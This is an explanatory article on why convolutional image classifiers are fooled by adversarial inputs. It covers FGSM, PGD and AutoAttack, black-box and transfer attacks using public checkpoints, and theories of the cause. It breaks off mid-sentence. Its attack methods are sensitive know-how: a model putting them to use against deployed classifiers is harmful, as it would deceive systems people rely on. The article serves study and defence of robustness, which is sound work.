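# Why convolutional image classifiers are vulnerable to adversarial inputs, and how public pretraining adds to it

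## What is an adversarial example, and how is one made?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly to make a classifier mislabel it, while a person sees no relevant difference. Most research on the subject concerns convolutional neural networks (CNNs), a family of image classifiers that dominated computer vision in the 2010s and is still widely used. Developers usually download a CNN already trained on a large public collection of photographs and adapt it to their own task, so many products start from the same few pretrained networks. How much this shared origin helps an attacker depends on how adversarial examples work and why an image that fools one network often fools another.

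Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) introduced the term "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They chose a wrong label for a photograph, then used gradients to search for the smallest change that would make a network output that label. AlexNet, the CNN that had won the 2012 ImageNet competition, labelled subtly altered photographs of quite different things "ostrich". The US standards agency NIST (2025), in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, dates adversarial examples against spam filters to 2004 and credits Biggio and colleagues with independently discovering the same gradient-based method in 2013.

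*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) contains the best-known picture in the field. GoogLeNet, a CNN built at Google, classified a photograph as "panda" with 57.7% confidence. The researchers shifted the pixel values by 0.007 on GoogLeNet's internal scale, which corresponds to the smallest step an 8-bit image file can record. The result looks identical to the original, but the network classified it as "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence.

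### From pixels to a label

The network receives a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels as 150,528 numbers, with one red, one green and one blue brightness value for each pixel. Image files store each value as a whole number from 0 to 255, and software usually rescales it to between 0 and 1.

The first layer of a CNN holds a set of filters. A filter is a small grid of weights, say three by three. The network lays it over a patch of the image, multiplies each pixel value by the weight above it and adds up the products. A large sum means the patch matches the filter's pattern, for instance an edge between dark and light. The network slides the filter across the image, repeating the calculation with the same weights at every position, and the sums form a new grid. A function called a ReLU sets the negative sums to zero. The next layer applies its own filters to these grids, so it responds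 to combinations of edges. Later layers respond to combinations of those. Pooling steps between layers shrink the grids by keeping only the largest value in each small block.

The layers before the final one form the backbone, which outputs a list of numbers called features. The final classifying layer computes one score per class from these features, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one.

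In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) used a small network of this kind to read handwritten digits. It had two convolutional layers, with 32 and 64 filters, each followed by pooling, and then a fully connected layer of 1,024 units. It classified 99.2% of the test digits correctly, but only 6.4% when the simplest attack described below was allowed to make large changes to them.

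Such attacks use the same kind of gradient computation as training. During training, the loss measures how wrong the network's output is. Classifiers usually use the cross-entropy loss, −log p, where p is the probability that the network gives to the true label. At p = 0.9 the loss is about 0.11, and at p = 0.1 it is about 2.3. The training program computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights, meaning how fast the loss would rise or fall if each weight increased slightly, and then adjusts the weights to lower the loss. An attacker keeps the weights fixed and computes the gradient with respect to the pixels. This input gradient has one entry for every pixel value, and the entry's sign shows whether brightening or darkening that value would raise the loss. Computing it takes one forward pass and one backward pass through the network.

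### The definition, and how to measure a small change

Write x for the original image, y for its true label, f for the classifier and δ for the change. An adversarial example is then x + δ, where δ satisfies

f(x + δ) ≠ y, with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε,

and every value of x + δ stays within the legal range from 0 to 1. This is in substance the definition that Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, work with. They also require that the network classify x correctly to begin with. The number ε is the perturbation budget, the largest change that the attacker may make.

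‖δ‖ is the size of the change, which can be measured in more than one way. The ℓ∞ size is the largest change to any single value. With an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255, the attacker may change every value in the image by up to four of the 255 brightness steps. The ℓ2 size is the ordinary geometric length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. An ℓ2 budget limits the overall change, so the attacker can change many values slightly or a few values a lot. Croce and Hein tested one ImageNet network with an ℓ2 budget of 3, enough to turn nine values from black to full brightness or to shift all 150,528 by about two brightness steps each. Papers do not always scale the ℓ2 size in the same way. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) normalises it by the number of pixels, so its budget of 0.005 is on a different scale from the budget of 3 above.

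The budget stands in for the condition that a person sees no relevant difference, because the formula does not measure human perception directly. This substitution works only when the budget is small. Mądry and colleagues point out that an attacker who may change every pixel by more than 0.5 can turn any image into a uniform grey, which would fool any classifier and any person. Typical ℓ∞ budgets are 4/255 for ImageNet photographs and 8/255 (about 0.031) for CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures in ten classes. Researchers commonly use 0.3 for black-and-white handwritten digits, which stay legible under much larger changes.

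An untargeted attack succeeds if the network outputs any wrong label. A targeted attack has to produce one particular wrong label, which is strictly harder. The difference matters most on ImageNet, whose usual version has a thousand classes, many of them similar. Athalye and colleagues see little meaning in getting a network to label a German shepherd as a Doberman, so they recommend that attackers target a randomly chosen class. They recommend that defenders test against untargeted attacks, because those are harder to resist.

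Two numbers summarise the outcome of an attack. Robust accuracy is the share of inputs that the network still classifies correctly under attack. The attack success rate is the share of correctly classified inputs that the attack turns into errors. Both depend on the attack and its budget, so neither means much unless these are reported with it.

### One step, or many

The method behind the panda picture is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). It computes the input gradient once and moves every pixel value by the full budget in whichever direction raises the loss:

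x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL)

Here ∇ₓL is the input gradient, and "sign" replaces each of its entries with +1 or −1. The sizes of the entries don't matter because an ℓ∞ budget lets each input value change by up to ε independently of the others, so each should change by the full ε.

Suppose a classifier takes a three-pixel image, computes the score 2x₁ − 3x₂ + x₃, and outputs "cat" when the score is above zero and "dog" otherwise. The image (0.5, 0.4, 0.6) has a score of 0.4, so the output is "cat", which is correct. Raising the loss means lowering the score, so the first and third pixels should get darker and the second brighter. With ε = 0.1, the new image is (0.4, 0.5, 0.5), its score is −0.2, and the output is "dog". Of the eight ways to move each pixel up or down by 0.1, only this one takes the score below zero.

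For a linear classifier like this one, FGSM finds the most damaging change that the budget allows, as Goodfellow and colleagues note. They trained one to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, and a budget of 0.25 raised its error rate from 1.6% to 99%. For a deep network, FGSM only approximates the most damaging change, but the approximation is often good enough to fool the network. On CIFAR-10, with a budget of 0.1 on preprocessed images, it made a convolutional network misclassify 87.15% of the test set, with an average confidence of 96.6% in the wrong labels.

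The approximation fails when the gradient changes direction during the step. For example, adding one ReLU unit to the three-pixel classifier can make the score 2x₁ − 3x₂ + x₃ + 6·max(0, x₂ − 0.45). The extra term is zero at the starting image, so the gradient there is unchanged and FGSM still moves to (0.4, 0.5, 0.5). But once x₂ passes 0.45, brightening that pixel further raises the score. The final score is 0.1, so the classifier still outputs "cat".

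Projected gradient descent (PGD) deals with this by taking small steps and looking again after each one:

1. Start at the original image, or at a random point within the budget around it.
2. Compute the input gradient at the current image.
3. Move every value by a small step α in the direction of the gradient's sign.
4. Wherever a value has moved more than ε from the original, pull it back to the edge of the budget, and keep all values between 0 and 1. This is the projection.
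5. Return to the second step, for a fixed number of rounds.

In one line, x⁽ᵗ⁺¹⁾ = Π(x⁽ᵗ⁾ + α · sign(∇ₓL)), where Π is the projection. With α = 0.04 and the same budget of 0.1, the modified three-pixel classifier gives way on the third round:

| Round | Image | Score | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (0.50, 0.40, 0.60) | 0.40 | cat |
| 1 | (0.46, 0.44, 0.56) | 0.16 | cat |
| 2 | (0.42, 0.48, 0.52) | 0.10 | cat |
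| 3 | (0.40, 0.44, 0.50) | −0.02 | dog |

In the third round, the second pixel's gradient has changed sign, so its value moves in the opposite direction, and the projection stops the other two at the limit of the budget.

Real networks behave in the same way. Mądry and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network on adversarial examples made afresh at each training step, a method called adversarial training. The network classified 87.3% of clean images correctly. Under attacks with a budget of 8/255, its accuracy fell as the attacker took more steps, from 56.1% after FGSM, which takes one, to 50.0% after seven steps of PGD and 45.8% after twenty. They also restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images, and it reached nearly the same loss every time. They therefore conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better.

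### Why a weak attack makes a network look robust

That conjecture assumes that gradients are useful, and a network can lack useful gradients without being any safer. Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, whose designers all claimed they could withstand an attacker with full access. Seven appeared strong because of what Athalye and colleagues call obfuscated gradients. Some included a step with no usable derivative, some added randomness that made each single gradient unreliable, and some ran so many computations in sequence that the gradient vanished or exploded. Adversarial examples still existed within the budget, but PGD could not find them. Athalye and colleagues adapted their attacks to each defence and broke six of the seven completely and one in part.

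Rounding can also make the attacker's gradient vanish by accident. The gradient of the cross-entropy is a weighted sum in which the true class has weight p − 1, where p is its probability, and every other class is weighted by its own probability. If the network is extremely confident, p rounds to exactly 1, all the weights become zero, and the gradient vanishes. Multiplying all of a network's scores by a thousand can produce this effect without changing its decisions. Croce and Hein found a published CIFAR-10 defence of this sort that kept 79.67% accuracy against a PGD attack on the cross-entropy but 40.22% against a stronger set of attacks.

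AutoAttack is that stronger set. Croce and Hein assembled it so that nobody testing a defence would have to tune an attack by hand, or could tune it badly. It has four parts:

- a version of PGD on the cross-entropy that chooses its own step size, halving it when progress stalls;
- the same method on a different loss, which divides the gap between the two highest scores by the gap between the first and the third, so that rescaling the scores has no effect (the version in AutoAttack aims at nine wrong classes in turn);
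- FAB, which looks for the smallest change that crosses into another class;
- Square Attack, which uses no gradients at all and proceeds by random search, with up to 5,000 queries.

An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it. Croce and Hein ran the four attacks on 49 deterministic networks from recent papers, and for all but one they measured lower robust accuracy than the papers had reported. For 13 networks the difference was more than ten percentage points. The developers of one CIFAR-10 defence had reported 31.4% robust accuracy, but its accuracy was 89.48% against the first attack in the list and 0.00% against the second.

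AutoAttack is still the usual test of robustness in 2026. RobustBench, the public ranking of robust networks, records each entry's clean accuracy and its accuracy under AutoAttack (*VanillaBench*, 2026), and *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) calls AutoAttack the benchmark's standard tool. Relying on a single attack can still make a network look more robust than it is. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) reports that an ordinary ResNet-152, a deep CNN trained to recognise faces, falls from 95.8% accuracy to zero under AutoAttack at a budget of 0.031. A variant trained to protect privacy keeps 88.8% accuracy against Square Attack alone, but also falls to zero against all four of AutoAttack's attacks.

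A score under AutoAttack is an upper limit on robustness, since a better attack may succeed where these four failed. Croce and Hein proposed it as a minimum test. *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks* (2025) attributes part of the remaining overestimate to floating-point errors in the gradients, and *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)* (2026) presents an attack tailored to defences that add dummy classes to a network's output. Athalye and colleagues listed five signs that a network's gradients are obscured, such as one-step attacks beating iterative ones, or an attack with an unlimited budget not always succeeding. They said that the list might not cover every case. Other researchers still used it as a sufficient test, which Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) show to be unsafe in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense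 of Security*.

### What the attacker knows

FGSM and PGD need the input gradient, which the attacker computes using the network's weights. Attacks that use the target network's own weights and gradients are called white-box attacks. NIST acknowledges that full access is a very strong assumption and recommends these attacks mainly for testing the worst case.

In a black-box attack, the attacker knows little or nothing about the network but may be able to submit images and read its answers. If the answers include confidence scores, the attacker can estimate the gradient by making small changes to an image and measuring how the scores change. If the answers are only labels, the attacker can search along the boundary between two classes. According to NIST, recent methods typically need fewer than a thousand queries per image.

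In a transfer attack, the attacker makes an adversarial example without querying the target, which is the network they want to fool. They use PGD or a similar method on a surrogate, a second network whose weights they have (NIST calls it the substitute model), and then submit the finished image to the target. The attack works only to the extent that the two networks make the same mistakes.

Gray-box cases fall between full access and no access. The attacker may know the architecture but not the weights, or have data similar to the training data. Many commercial classifiers are gray-box cases because their final weights are private but the weights they started from are publicly available online.

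### Pretraining, and what two networks can share

Pretraining means training a network on a large general dataset, such as the photographs of ImageNet, before training it for a specific task. The developer saves the resulting weights in a file called a checkpoint and often publishes it. Someone with a few thousand X-rays can then fine-tune the network by downloading the checkpoint, replacing the final classifying layer with a new one for "healthy" and "diseased", and continuing training on the X-rays. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025), a benchmark of 40 public backbones, distinguishes full fine-tuning, which changes all the weights, from linear probing, which trains only the new final layer and keeps the backbone (the layers before it) frozen. A classifier made by linear probing therefore computes exactly the same features as the public checkpoint.

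Networks are pretrained, not datasets, although people sometimes speak of "pretrained datasets". ImageNet is a collection of labelled pictures and has no weights, so nobody can compute a gradient through it. An attacker who has the checkpoint has the exact weights the target started from, while an attacker who has only the dataset must first train a surrogate on it, and the surrogate's weights will differ from the target's.

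That leaves four things that two networks may have in common. Take two clinics that each build an X-ray classifier:

| What the networks share | How it comes about |
|---|---|
| Starting weights | Both clinics download the same checkpoint |
| Pretraining data | One starts from a ResNet-50 checkpoint and the other from a ConvNeXt checkpoint (two CNN designs), both trained on ImageNet |
| Task data | Both train on the same public collection of X-rays |
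| Architecture | Both use the ResNet-50 design, but each trains it from random weights on its own X-rays |

These four factors overlap in practice. Two clinics that use the same starting weights necessarily share the pretraining data and the backbone's architecture, and if they also rely on the same public X-rays, they share all four. A high success rate for a transfer attack between them would then not show which factor was responsible. *Adversarial Attack Vulnerability of Medical Image Analysis Systems* (Bortsova, González-Gonzalo and colleagues, 2020) found that most earlier work on transfer had this problem, because it trained target and surrogate on exactly the same images, with the same preprocessing and the same way of setting the initial weights. The paper instead varied the initial weights (from ImageNet or random), the training data and the architecture separately.

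## Why is almost any trained image classifier vulnerable?

A classifier can be vulnerable without convolution or pretraining. The linear classifier that distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s used neither, and FGSM raised its error rate to 99%. Researchers have proposed several causes that would affect almost any trained classifier, and more than one may operate in the same network. The evidence for some comes from proofs about simplified models, and for others from experiments.

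### Many small changes add up

Goodfellow and colleagues argued in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that deep networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like linear functions. Earlier explanations had blamed their extreme nonlinearity, perhaps combined with overfitting.

A linear unit multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the products, giving w·x. If an attacker adds a change δ to the image, the sum becomes w·x + w·δ. As in FGSM, the attacker raises the sum most by moving every value by the full budget ε, up where its weight is positive and down where it is negative. The sum then grows by ε·m·n, where n is the number of inputs and m is the average absolute value of the weights.

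A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has n = 150,528. If every weight has size 0.01 and ε is 4/255, the output shifts by

(4/255) × 0.01 × 150,528 ≈ 23.6.

If each value instead moves by the same amount in a random direction, most of the contributions cancel, and the shift has an average of zero and a standard deviation of ε·m·√n, or about 0.06. An attacker who chooses the signs produces a shift √n times this standard deviation, here 388 times. This is why a network can tolerate random noise and still fail under attack, and why training on noise helps so little. In Goodfellow and colleagues' experiments, an ordinary digit network misclassified 89.4% of FGSM examples. Training on images with random noise of the same size lowered this only to 86.2%, while training on adversarial examples lowered it to 17.9%.

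For a single linear unit, the argument is a proof, but a large shift in the score does not always change the label. In the example, an image with a score of 10 changes class and an image with a score of 100 does not. The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) gives the general condition for ℓ2 attacks: a small change is enough when the score is small compared with the length of the weight vector. If the scores of clean images grow with n as fast as the attacker's shift does, larger images are no easier to attack. According to *Verifying the Causes of Adversarial Examples* (2020), one limitation of the linear explanation is that linear classifiers do not always suffer from adversarial examples in experiments.

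Extending the linear explanation from one unit to a deep network is a conjecture. A ReLU passes positive sums on unchanged, so a ReLU network divides the space of images into regions, and its output is exactly linear within each one. Goodfellow and colleagues took the success of FGSM as evidence that networks are linear enough for small changes to add up. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this assumption by finding the regions along a straight line from an image. The adversarial example lay in a different region from the original, and the network was significantly less linear in the FGSM direction than in random ones. The strict version of the linear explanation is therefore wrong, but these results don't rule out a weaker version, in which the gradient at the original image predicts most of the damage even though the network isn't linear all the way to the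 adversarial example.

### Larger images give the attacker more to work with

To a first approximation, an ℓ∞ attack of size ε raises the loss by ε times the sum of the absolute entries of the input gradient. Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018) tested this approximation in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* by training CNNs of one design on CIFAR-10 with several methods and strengths of regularisation. The average size of the gradient predicted a network's vulnerability almost perfectly, whichever method was used.

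They also corrected the linear argument, which treats the size of a weight as fixed. Developers give a unit with more inputs smaller starting weights to keep its output in a usable range. For a unit with n inputs, the typical weight shrinks like 1/√n, so the amount an attacker can shift the output grows like √n instead of n. A 224×224 image has 49 times as many values as a 32×32 one, but with properly scaled weights the shift is seven times larger instead of 49.

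Simon-Gabriel and colleagues proved that this square-root growth holds for almost any ReLU network at initialisation, with fully connected and convolutional layers in any order. The proof assumes that the weights are independent and average zero, which stops being true once training starts. It also doesn't cover residual networks such as ResNet, because their shortcut connections break its assumption about scaling.

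The evidence for trained networks is experimental. The researchers enlarged CIFAR-10 images from 32 pixels a side to 64, 128 and 256 by copying neighbouring pixels, which adds inputs but no information, and trained a separate CNN for each size. Accuracy was the same at every size, but the gradients grew with √n and the networks became more vulnerable. Adversarial training weakened this dependence on size and removed it when strong enough, though accuracy began to fall at about that strength. Higher input dimension therefore makes an ordinarily trained network more vulnerable, but adversarial training can counteract the effect.

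### Networks that have learned nothing

Several theorems show that a network can be vulnerable before any training. Amit Daniely and Hadas Shacham proved that random fully connected ReLU networks have adversarial examples if each layer is narrower than the one before. Later work removed the condition on width and showed that a single gradient step can find these examples. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (Daniely, 2025) extended the result to convolutional networks.

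The theorem concerns a network f with two classes, given by the sign of its output. The input x₀ has n positions with d numbers at each position, so d is the number of channels and not the number of pixels. The first layer is convolutional and has random weights. The later layers can be of any kind, as long as the activation functions are odd, meaning that σ(−x) = −σ(x), and d is even. Write s for the spectral norm of x₀, the most that x₀ can stretch a vector of length one when arranged as a d-by-n matrix. Then for any τ, with probability at least 1 − 2e^(−τ²/32), either f(x₀) is exactly zero or some input x has the opposite class and satisfies

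‖x − x₀‖ ≤ τ·s / √(d − 2),

where ‖ ‖ is the ℓ2 size.

The proof starts by treating the d channel values at each position of the input as a point in d-dimensional space and applying the same rotation at every position. Any rotation leaves the distribution of the random filters unchanged, so drawing a random network for a fixed image is equivalent to fixing the network and drawing a random rotated copy of the image.

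Next, the two classes contain equal shares of the rotated copies. With odd activations, reversing the sign of every input value also reverses the sign of the output. When d is even, reversing the input is a rotation, so every copy in one class is paired with one in the other.

The last step uses isoperimetry, which concerns how fast a region grows when its boundary moves outwards. In high dimensions, adding a thin layer to a region that fills half the space is enough to cover nearly all of it. Here, at most a fraction e^(−(d−2)r²/(32s²)) of the copies lie further than r from a given class. Almost every copy therefore lies close to both classes, and setting r = τ·s/√(d − 2) gives the theorem.

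ReLU is not an odd function, so Daniely proves a second version of the result for it. This version covers networks of fixed depth and requires that d and the number of channels in every layer be much larger than log(nd). The two classes may differ in size, but with high probability each still contains at least a fraction 1/log d of the rotated copies.

The bound is strong when d is large. In a fully connected network, which the theorem treats as having a single position, d is the full 150,528. With τ = 16, the probability exceeds 99.9%, and the change is at most about 4% of the image's length. For a uniform mid-grey image, a 4% change is equivalent to shifting every value by about five of the 255 brightness steps.

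For a colour photograph, d = 3, and the bound gives no useful guarantee. The first version does not apply because 3 is odd, and 3 is not much larger than log(nd), which is about 12. Even with d = 3 put into the formula, the probability is above zero only when τ exceeds 4.7. Since s is at least the image's length divided by √3, the permitted change is then at least 2.7 times the image's length. Reversing the sign of every value always flips the class, and that takes a change of only twice the image's length. Daniely's theorem therefore shows that random convolution is fragile on inputs with many channels, but it does not cover ordinary colour images.

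The main objection to all these results is that they concern untrained networks, which nobody uses. Training could in principle remove the weakness, and Daniely's proof doesn't show how to find the adversarial example. The proof does show that a network can be vulnerable without having learned anything.

Other theorems apply isoperimetry to the images instead of the weights and cover every possible classifier. If the data filled a sphere or a cube evenly, any division into a few large classes would leave most points close to another class. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues object that photographs do not fill their space evenly, because neighbouring pixels resemble each other, especially at higher resolutions.

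### Robustness takes more training examples

Other causes lie in the training data. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, proved that the number of examples that is enough for accuracy can be far too small for robustness. In their model each class is a round cloud of points in d dimensions (d now counts all the inputs):

x = y·θ + noise, with y = +1 or −1.

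Each coordinate of the class centre θ has a size of about 1, and the noise in each coordinate has a standard deviation σ of up to about d^(1/4), which is near 20 for a photograph. A learner can't reliably tell the class from one coordinate, but it can from all of them together. It can reach 99% accuracy with one labelled example by multiplying the example by its label and using the result as the weight vector of a linear classifier.

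These weights are mostly noise, which an attacker can exploit. The evidence for the correct class adds up to roughly d, while an ℓ∞ attack shifts the score by roughly ε·d·σ. Averaging over n examples divides the noise in the weights by √n, so the attack stops working once n exceeds about ε²σ², or on the order of ε²√d. Schmidt and colleagues proved that no learning method can do much better. With fewer than about ε²√d/log d examples, any method produces a classifier that gets about half of the attacked inputs wrong, which is no better than always answering the same class.

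Their experiments supported this. A wide residual network trained adversarially on CIFAR-10 classified its training images almost perfectly even under attack. On new images, its accuracy was about 87% without an attack but only 47% under attack, which was the best published robust accuracy in 2018.

Too little training data may explain why real image classifiers are vulnerable, but this is a conjecture, and Schmidt and colleagues showed that the need for extra data depends on the dataset and the type of classifier. In their second model, every input value is +1 or −1, roughly like the black and white pixels of handwritten digits. Linear classifiers again need many more examples to be robust. But a classifier that first rounds each value back to +1 or −1 removes any small perturbation and needs no extra examples. Adding such a rounding step also greatly reduced the number of examples needed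 on real digits.

### Accuracy and robustness can pull apart

More data would not help if the most accurate classifier were itself fragile. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, constructed a task where this is so. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the input has d + 1 features:

x₁ = +y with probability p, and −y with probability 1 − p

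x₂, …, x_{d+1} ~ N(ηy, 1), independently.

N(ηy, 1) is a normal distribution with mean ηy and standard deviation 1. With p = 0.95, the first feature matches the label 95% of the time. Each of the others is almost useless alone because η is small, but their average predicts the label better than the first feature does. With d = 10,000 and η = 0.03, the average has a mean of 0.03y and a standard deviation of 0.01, so its sign gives the correct label more than 99.8% of the time.

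An attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of 2η = 0.06 can move every weak feature by that much towards the wrong class. Their average then has a mean of −0.03y, and its sign is wrong more than 99.8% of the time. The same attack barely affects x₁, which would have to move by more than 1 to change sign. Features that predict the label but can be reversed by a tiny change, such as x₂ to x_{d+1}, are called non-robust features.

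Tsipras and colleagues proved that every classifier faces this conflict. If its standard accuracy is at least 1 − δ, its robust accuracy against a budget of 2η is at most pδ/(1 − p). With p = 0.95, a classifier that is 99% accurate is at most 19% accurate under attack, and one that is 96% accurate is at most 76% accurate. Because x₁ is wrong in one of every 20 clean examples, a very accurate classifier must use the weak features to correct it. An attacker can make an ordinary example look exactly like one of these exceptions, so that the classifier goes against x₁ when x₁ is right. Even unlimited data would not help, because the conflict comes from the task itself. Adversarial training does help, but it lowers standard accuracy. In this model, it produces a linear classifier that uses x₁ and is 95% accurate with or without the attack.

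Real networks show a similar pattern. When Tsipras and colleagues trained networks on small sets of digit images, adversarial training improved standard accuracy. With more training images, the adversarially trained networks had lower standard accuracy than ordinary ones. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues noticed that, within single training runs, the last few points of accuracy came with much larger gradients and much less robustness.

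The theorem holds, but its relevance to photographs is disputed. Sanyal, Dokania and colleagues (2020) point out in *How benign is benign overfitting?* that it assumes data for which no classifier can be both accurate and robust. They argue that people classify photographs both accurately and robustly, and they cite measurements showing that the classes in standard image datasets are already well separated. Tsipras and colleagues had partly anticipated this objection with two replies. The first is that people score lower than networks on some benchmarks, possibly because the networks use fragile patterns that people ignore. The second is that a network can rely on such patterns even when a robust alternative exists. The second reply seems stronger, but it changes the claim, because the conflict would then come from how networks learn, and a better training method could in principle remove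 it.

### Mislabelled training images

Sanyal and colleagues proposed a different cause, errors in the labels. Networks usually train until they classify every training image as labelled, including the mislabelled ones. Suppose someone labelled a photograph of a cat as "dog". A network that has memorised this label classifies the photograph as "dog", so any cat picture within the perturbation budget of that photograph can be altered to match it and be misclassified. Theorists call memorising wrong labels "benign overfitting" because the network can still score well on new images, which rarely coincide with the mislabelled ones.

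Sanyal and colleagues inspected the images that robust networks failed to fit and found wrong labels in MNIST, the standard set of handwritten digits, and in CIFAR-10. Ordinary networks became more vulnerable as the researchers added wrong labels. Adversarially trained networks did not learn some of the wrong labels, but they also failed to learn some unusual images with correct labels, which partly explains their lower accuracy.

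Paleka and Sanyal (2022) proved a general version for two classes in *A law of adversarial risk, interpolation, and label noise*. The result assumes that N balls, each with a radius of half the perturbation budget, cover the region that contains the data. If the training set is large enough compared with N divided by the share of wrong labels, any classifier that fits all the labels is vulnerable on at least a quarter of inputs, whatever its type and however it was trained. *The Surprising Harmfulness of Benign Overfitting for Adversarial Robustness* (2024) proves that fitting noise can greatly increase vulnerability even when the function to be learned is itself robust.

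Paleka and Sanyal raise the main objection to their own theorem, which is that the number of balls grows exponentially with the number of inputs. For handwritten digits, the theorem would need more than 10^784 training images, yet the effect already appears with 50,000. They also proved that this requirement cannot be lowered without further assumptions. Something about how networks learn must therefore make the damage spread further than the theorem predicts, but explanations of what that is remain conjecture.

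Real labelling errors also do less harm than random ones. Paleka and Sanyal trained ResNet-34 networks on CIFAR-10 with labels from human annotators, about 9% of them wrong. The networks were almost as robust as those trained on clean labels, while the same share of random errors made networks clearly more vulnerable. People tend to mislabel unusual images, which have few close neighbours. Label noise is therefore a cause of vulnerability, but probably a minor one for ordinary datasets. Sanyal and colleagues also found that removing it does not make a network robust.

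### Features that share neurons

The newest proposal concerns how networks store what they have learned. In this line of work a feature is a direction in the space of a layer's activations that stands for some property of the input, such as fur or a wheel. A layer with 500 neurons has room for only 500 directions at right angles to each other. If most features are absent from most images, the network can store many more than 500 by letting the directions overlap slightly, an arrangement called superposition. The cost is interference. When the network reads off feature j, it gets

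aⱼ + Σ aᵢ (vᵢ · vⱼ), summed over all other features i,

where aᵢ is the strength of feature i and vᵢ is its direction. On ordinary images few features are active, so the sum stays small. An attacker can activate many at once. Suppose 400 features each overlap with the target by 0.05, and the attacker raises each of them by 0.05. Together they raise the reading of the target by 400 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 1. The arithmetic is that of the linear argument, with features in place of pixels.

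In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) tested a suggestion by Elhage and colleagues (2022) that networks are vulnerable because of superposition, meaning that they represent more features than they have neurons. They began with toy networks that had to reconstruct 100 features after squeezing them through 20 neurons. As they made the features rarer, the networks packed in more of them and, apart from one dip, became more vulnerable. Adversarial training reduced the packing. Gorton and Lewis then studied ResNet-18 models trained on ImageNet with different degrees of robustness. They could not count the features in these models directly, so they trained sparse autoencoders, which are networks that approximate a layer's activations as a sum of a few features. The autoencoders reconstructed the activations of the more robust models more accurately,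 which they took as a sign of less superposition. In the last stage of the network, PGD examples activated 351 features on average, compared with 126 for clean images.

In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) predicted attacks in a toy task with more classes than neurons. They calculated the most damaging changes from the overlaps between class directions. PGD found changes in nearly the same directions, with a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97, where 1 is an exact match. When the layer had as many neurons as classes, the overlaps disappeared, and none of 1,000 attacks succeeded.

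They then trained vision transformers, image networks that use attention instead of convolution, with a narrow layer just before the final one. On CIFAR-10, with two neurons for ten classes, the overlaps between classes predicted how an attack would affect the classes it was not aimed at, with a correlation of 0.89. With ten neurons, the correlation fell to 0.16. The researchers calculated the correlation only from successful attacks, so attacks evidently still worked with ten neurons, even though this kind of interference explained little about them. Stevinson and colleagues claim that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability, but not that it is necessary.

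If superposition were the main cause of vulnerability, adversarial training should always reduce superposition. The main counter-evidence comes from *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues, 2025), which used sparse autoencoders to estimate how many features a layer effectively stores before and after adversarial training. On ten-class problems, small networks stored up to 60% fewer features afterwards, as the hypothesis predicts. On two-class problems, they stored up to twice as many. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the early layers lost up to half of their features, while the deepest layers gained up to four times as many. Networks with spare capacity seem to become robust by adding features.

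This may be compatible with Gorton and Lewis's result, since ImageNet is a much harder task for a ResNet-18 than CIFAR-10 and leaves it less spare capacity. The two teams also used different indirect measures, both of which depend on how well the autoencoders work. Experiments have established that interference can cause vulnerability in toy networks, but how much it contributes in full-size classifiers is unknown. Limiting superposition through a network's architecture and then measuring its robustness would provide direct evidence, and Bereska and colleagues list this experiment as future work.

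## What does convolution add to the weakness?

None of the causes described so far depends on convolution, although several also operate in CNNs. A convolutional layer applies the same small filters at every position, whereas each unit in a fully connected layer has its own weight for every input value. Researchers have linked the shared weights to one weakness and the small filters to another. They have also blamed features that often accompany convolution, namely a reliance on texture, the steps that shrink the image between layers, and a training aid called batch normalisation. Only some of these researchers tested their explanation by changing the suspected part and attacking the resulting network.

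### Shift invariance

When a cat appears ten pixels further left in a photograph, a CNN's filter responses shift left with it. Many CNNs then average each filter's responses over the whole image, a step called global average pooling. The average doesn't depend on the cat's position, so the label stays the same. This property is called shift invariance, and it helps accuracy because an object's position rarely affects what the object is.

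*Shift Invariance Can Reduce Adversarial Robustness* (Ge, Singla and colleagues, 2021) shows that shift invariance can make a classifier easier to fool. Its example has two classes with one image each, a white dot and a black dot in the same place on a grey background. If grey is 0, white is 1 and black is −1, the two images differ by 2 in a single pixel. A fully connected classifier can put its boundary halfway between them, so an attacker needs a change of ℓ2 size 1, which amounts to turning the dot grey.

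A shift-invariant classifier has to recognise the white dot at all d positions. If it is linear, with weights w scaled so that their squares add up to 1, a white dot at position i scores wᵢ and a black dot there scores −wᵢ. The gap between the lowest-scoring white dot and the highest-scoring black dot is then twice the smallest weight. Since the d squares add up to 1, the smallest weight is at most 1/√d, and it equals 1/√d only when all the weights are equal. The shift-invariant linear classifier with the widest gap therefore weights every pixel equally, so it measures only average brightness. Its boundary is only 1/√d away from each image.

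The attack follows directly. The pixel values of the white-dot image add up to 1, and darkening every pixel by 1/d brings the sum down to 0. The ℓ2 size of this change is

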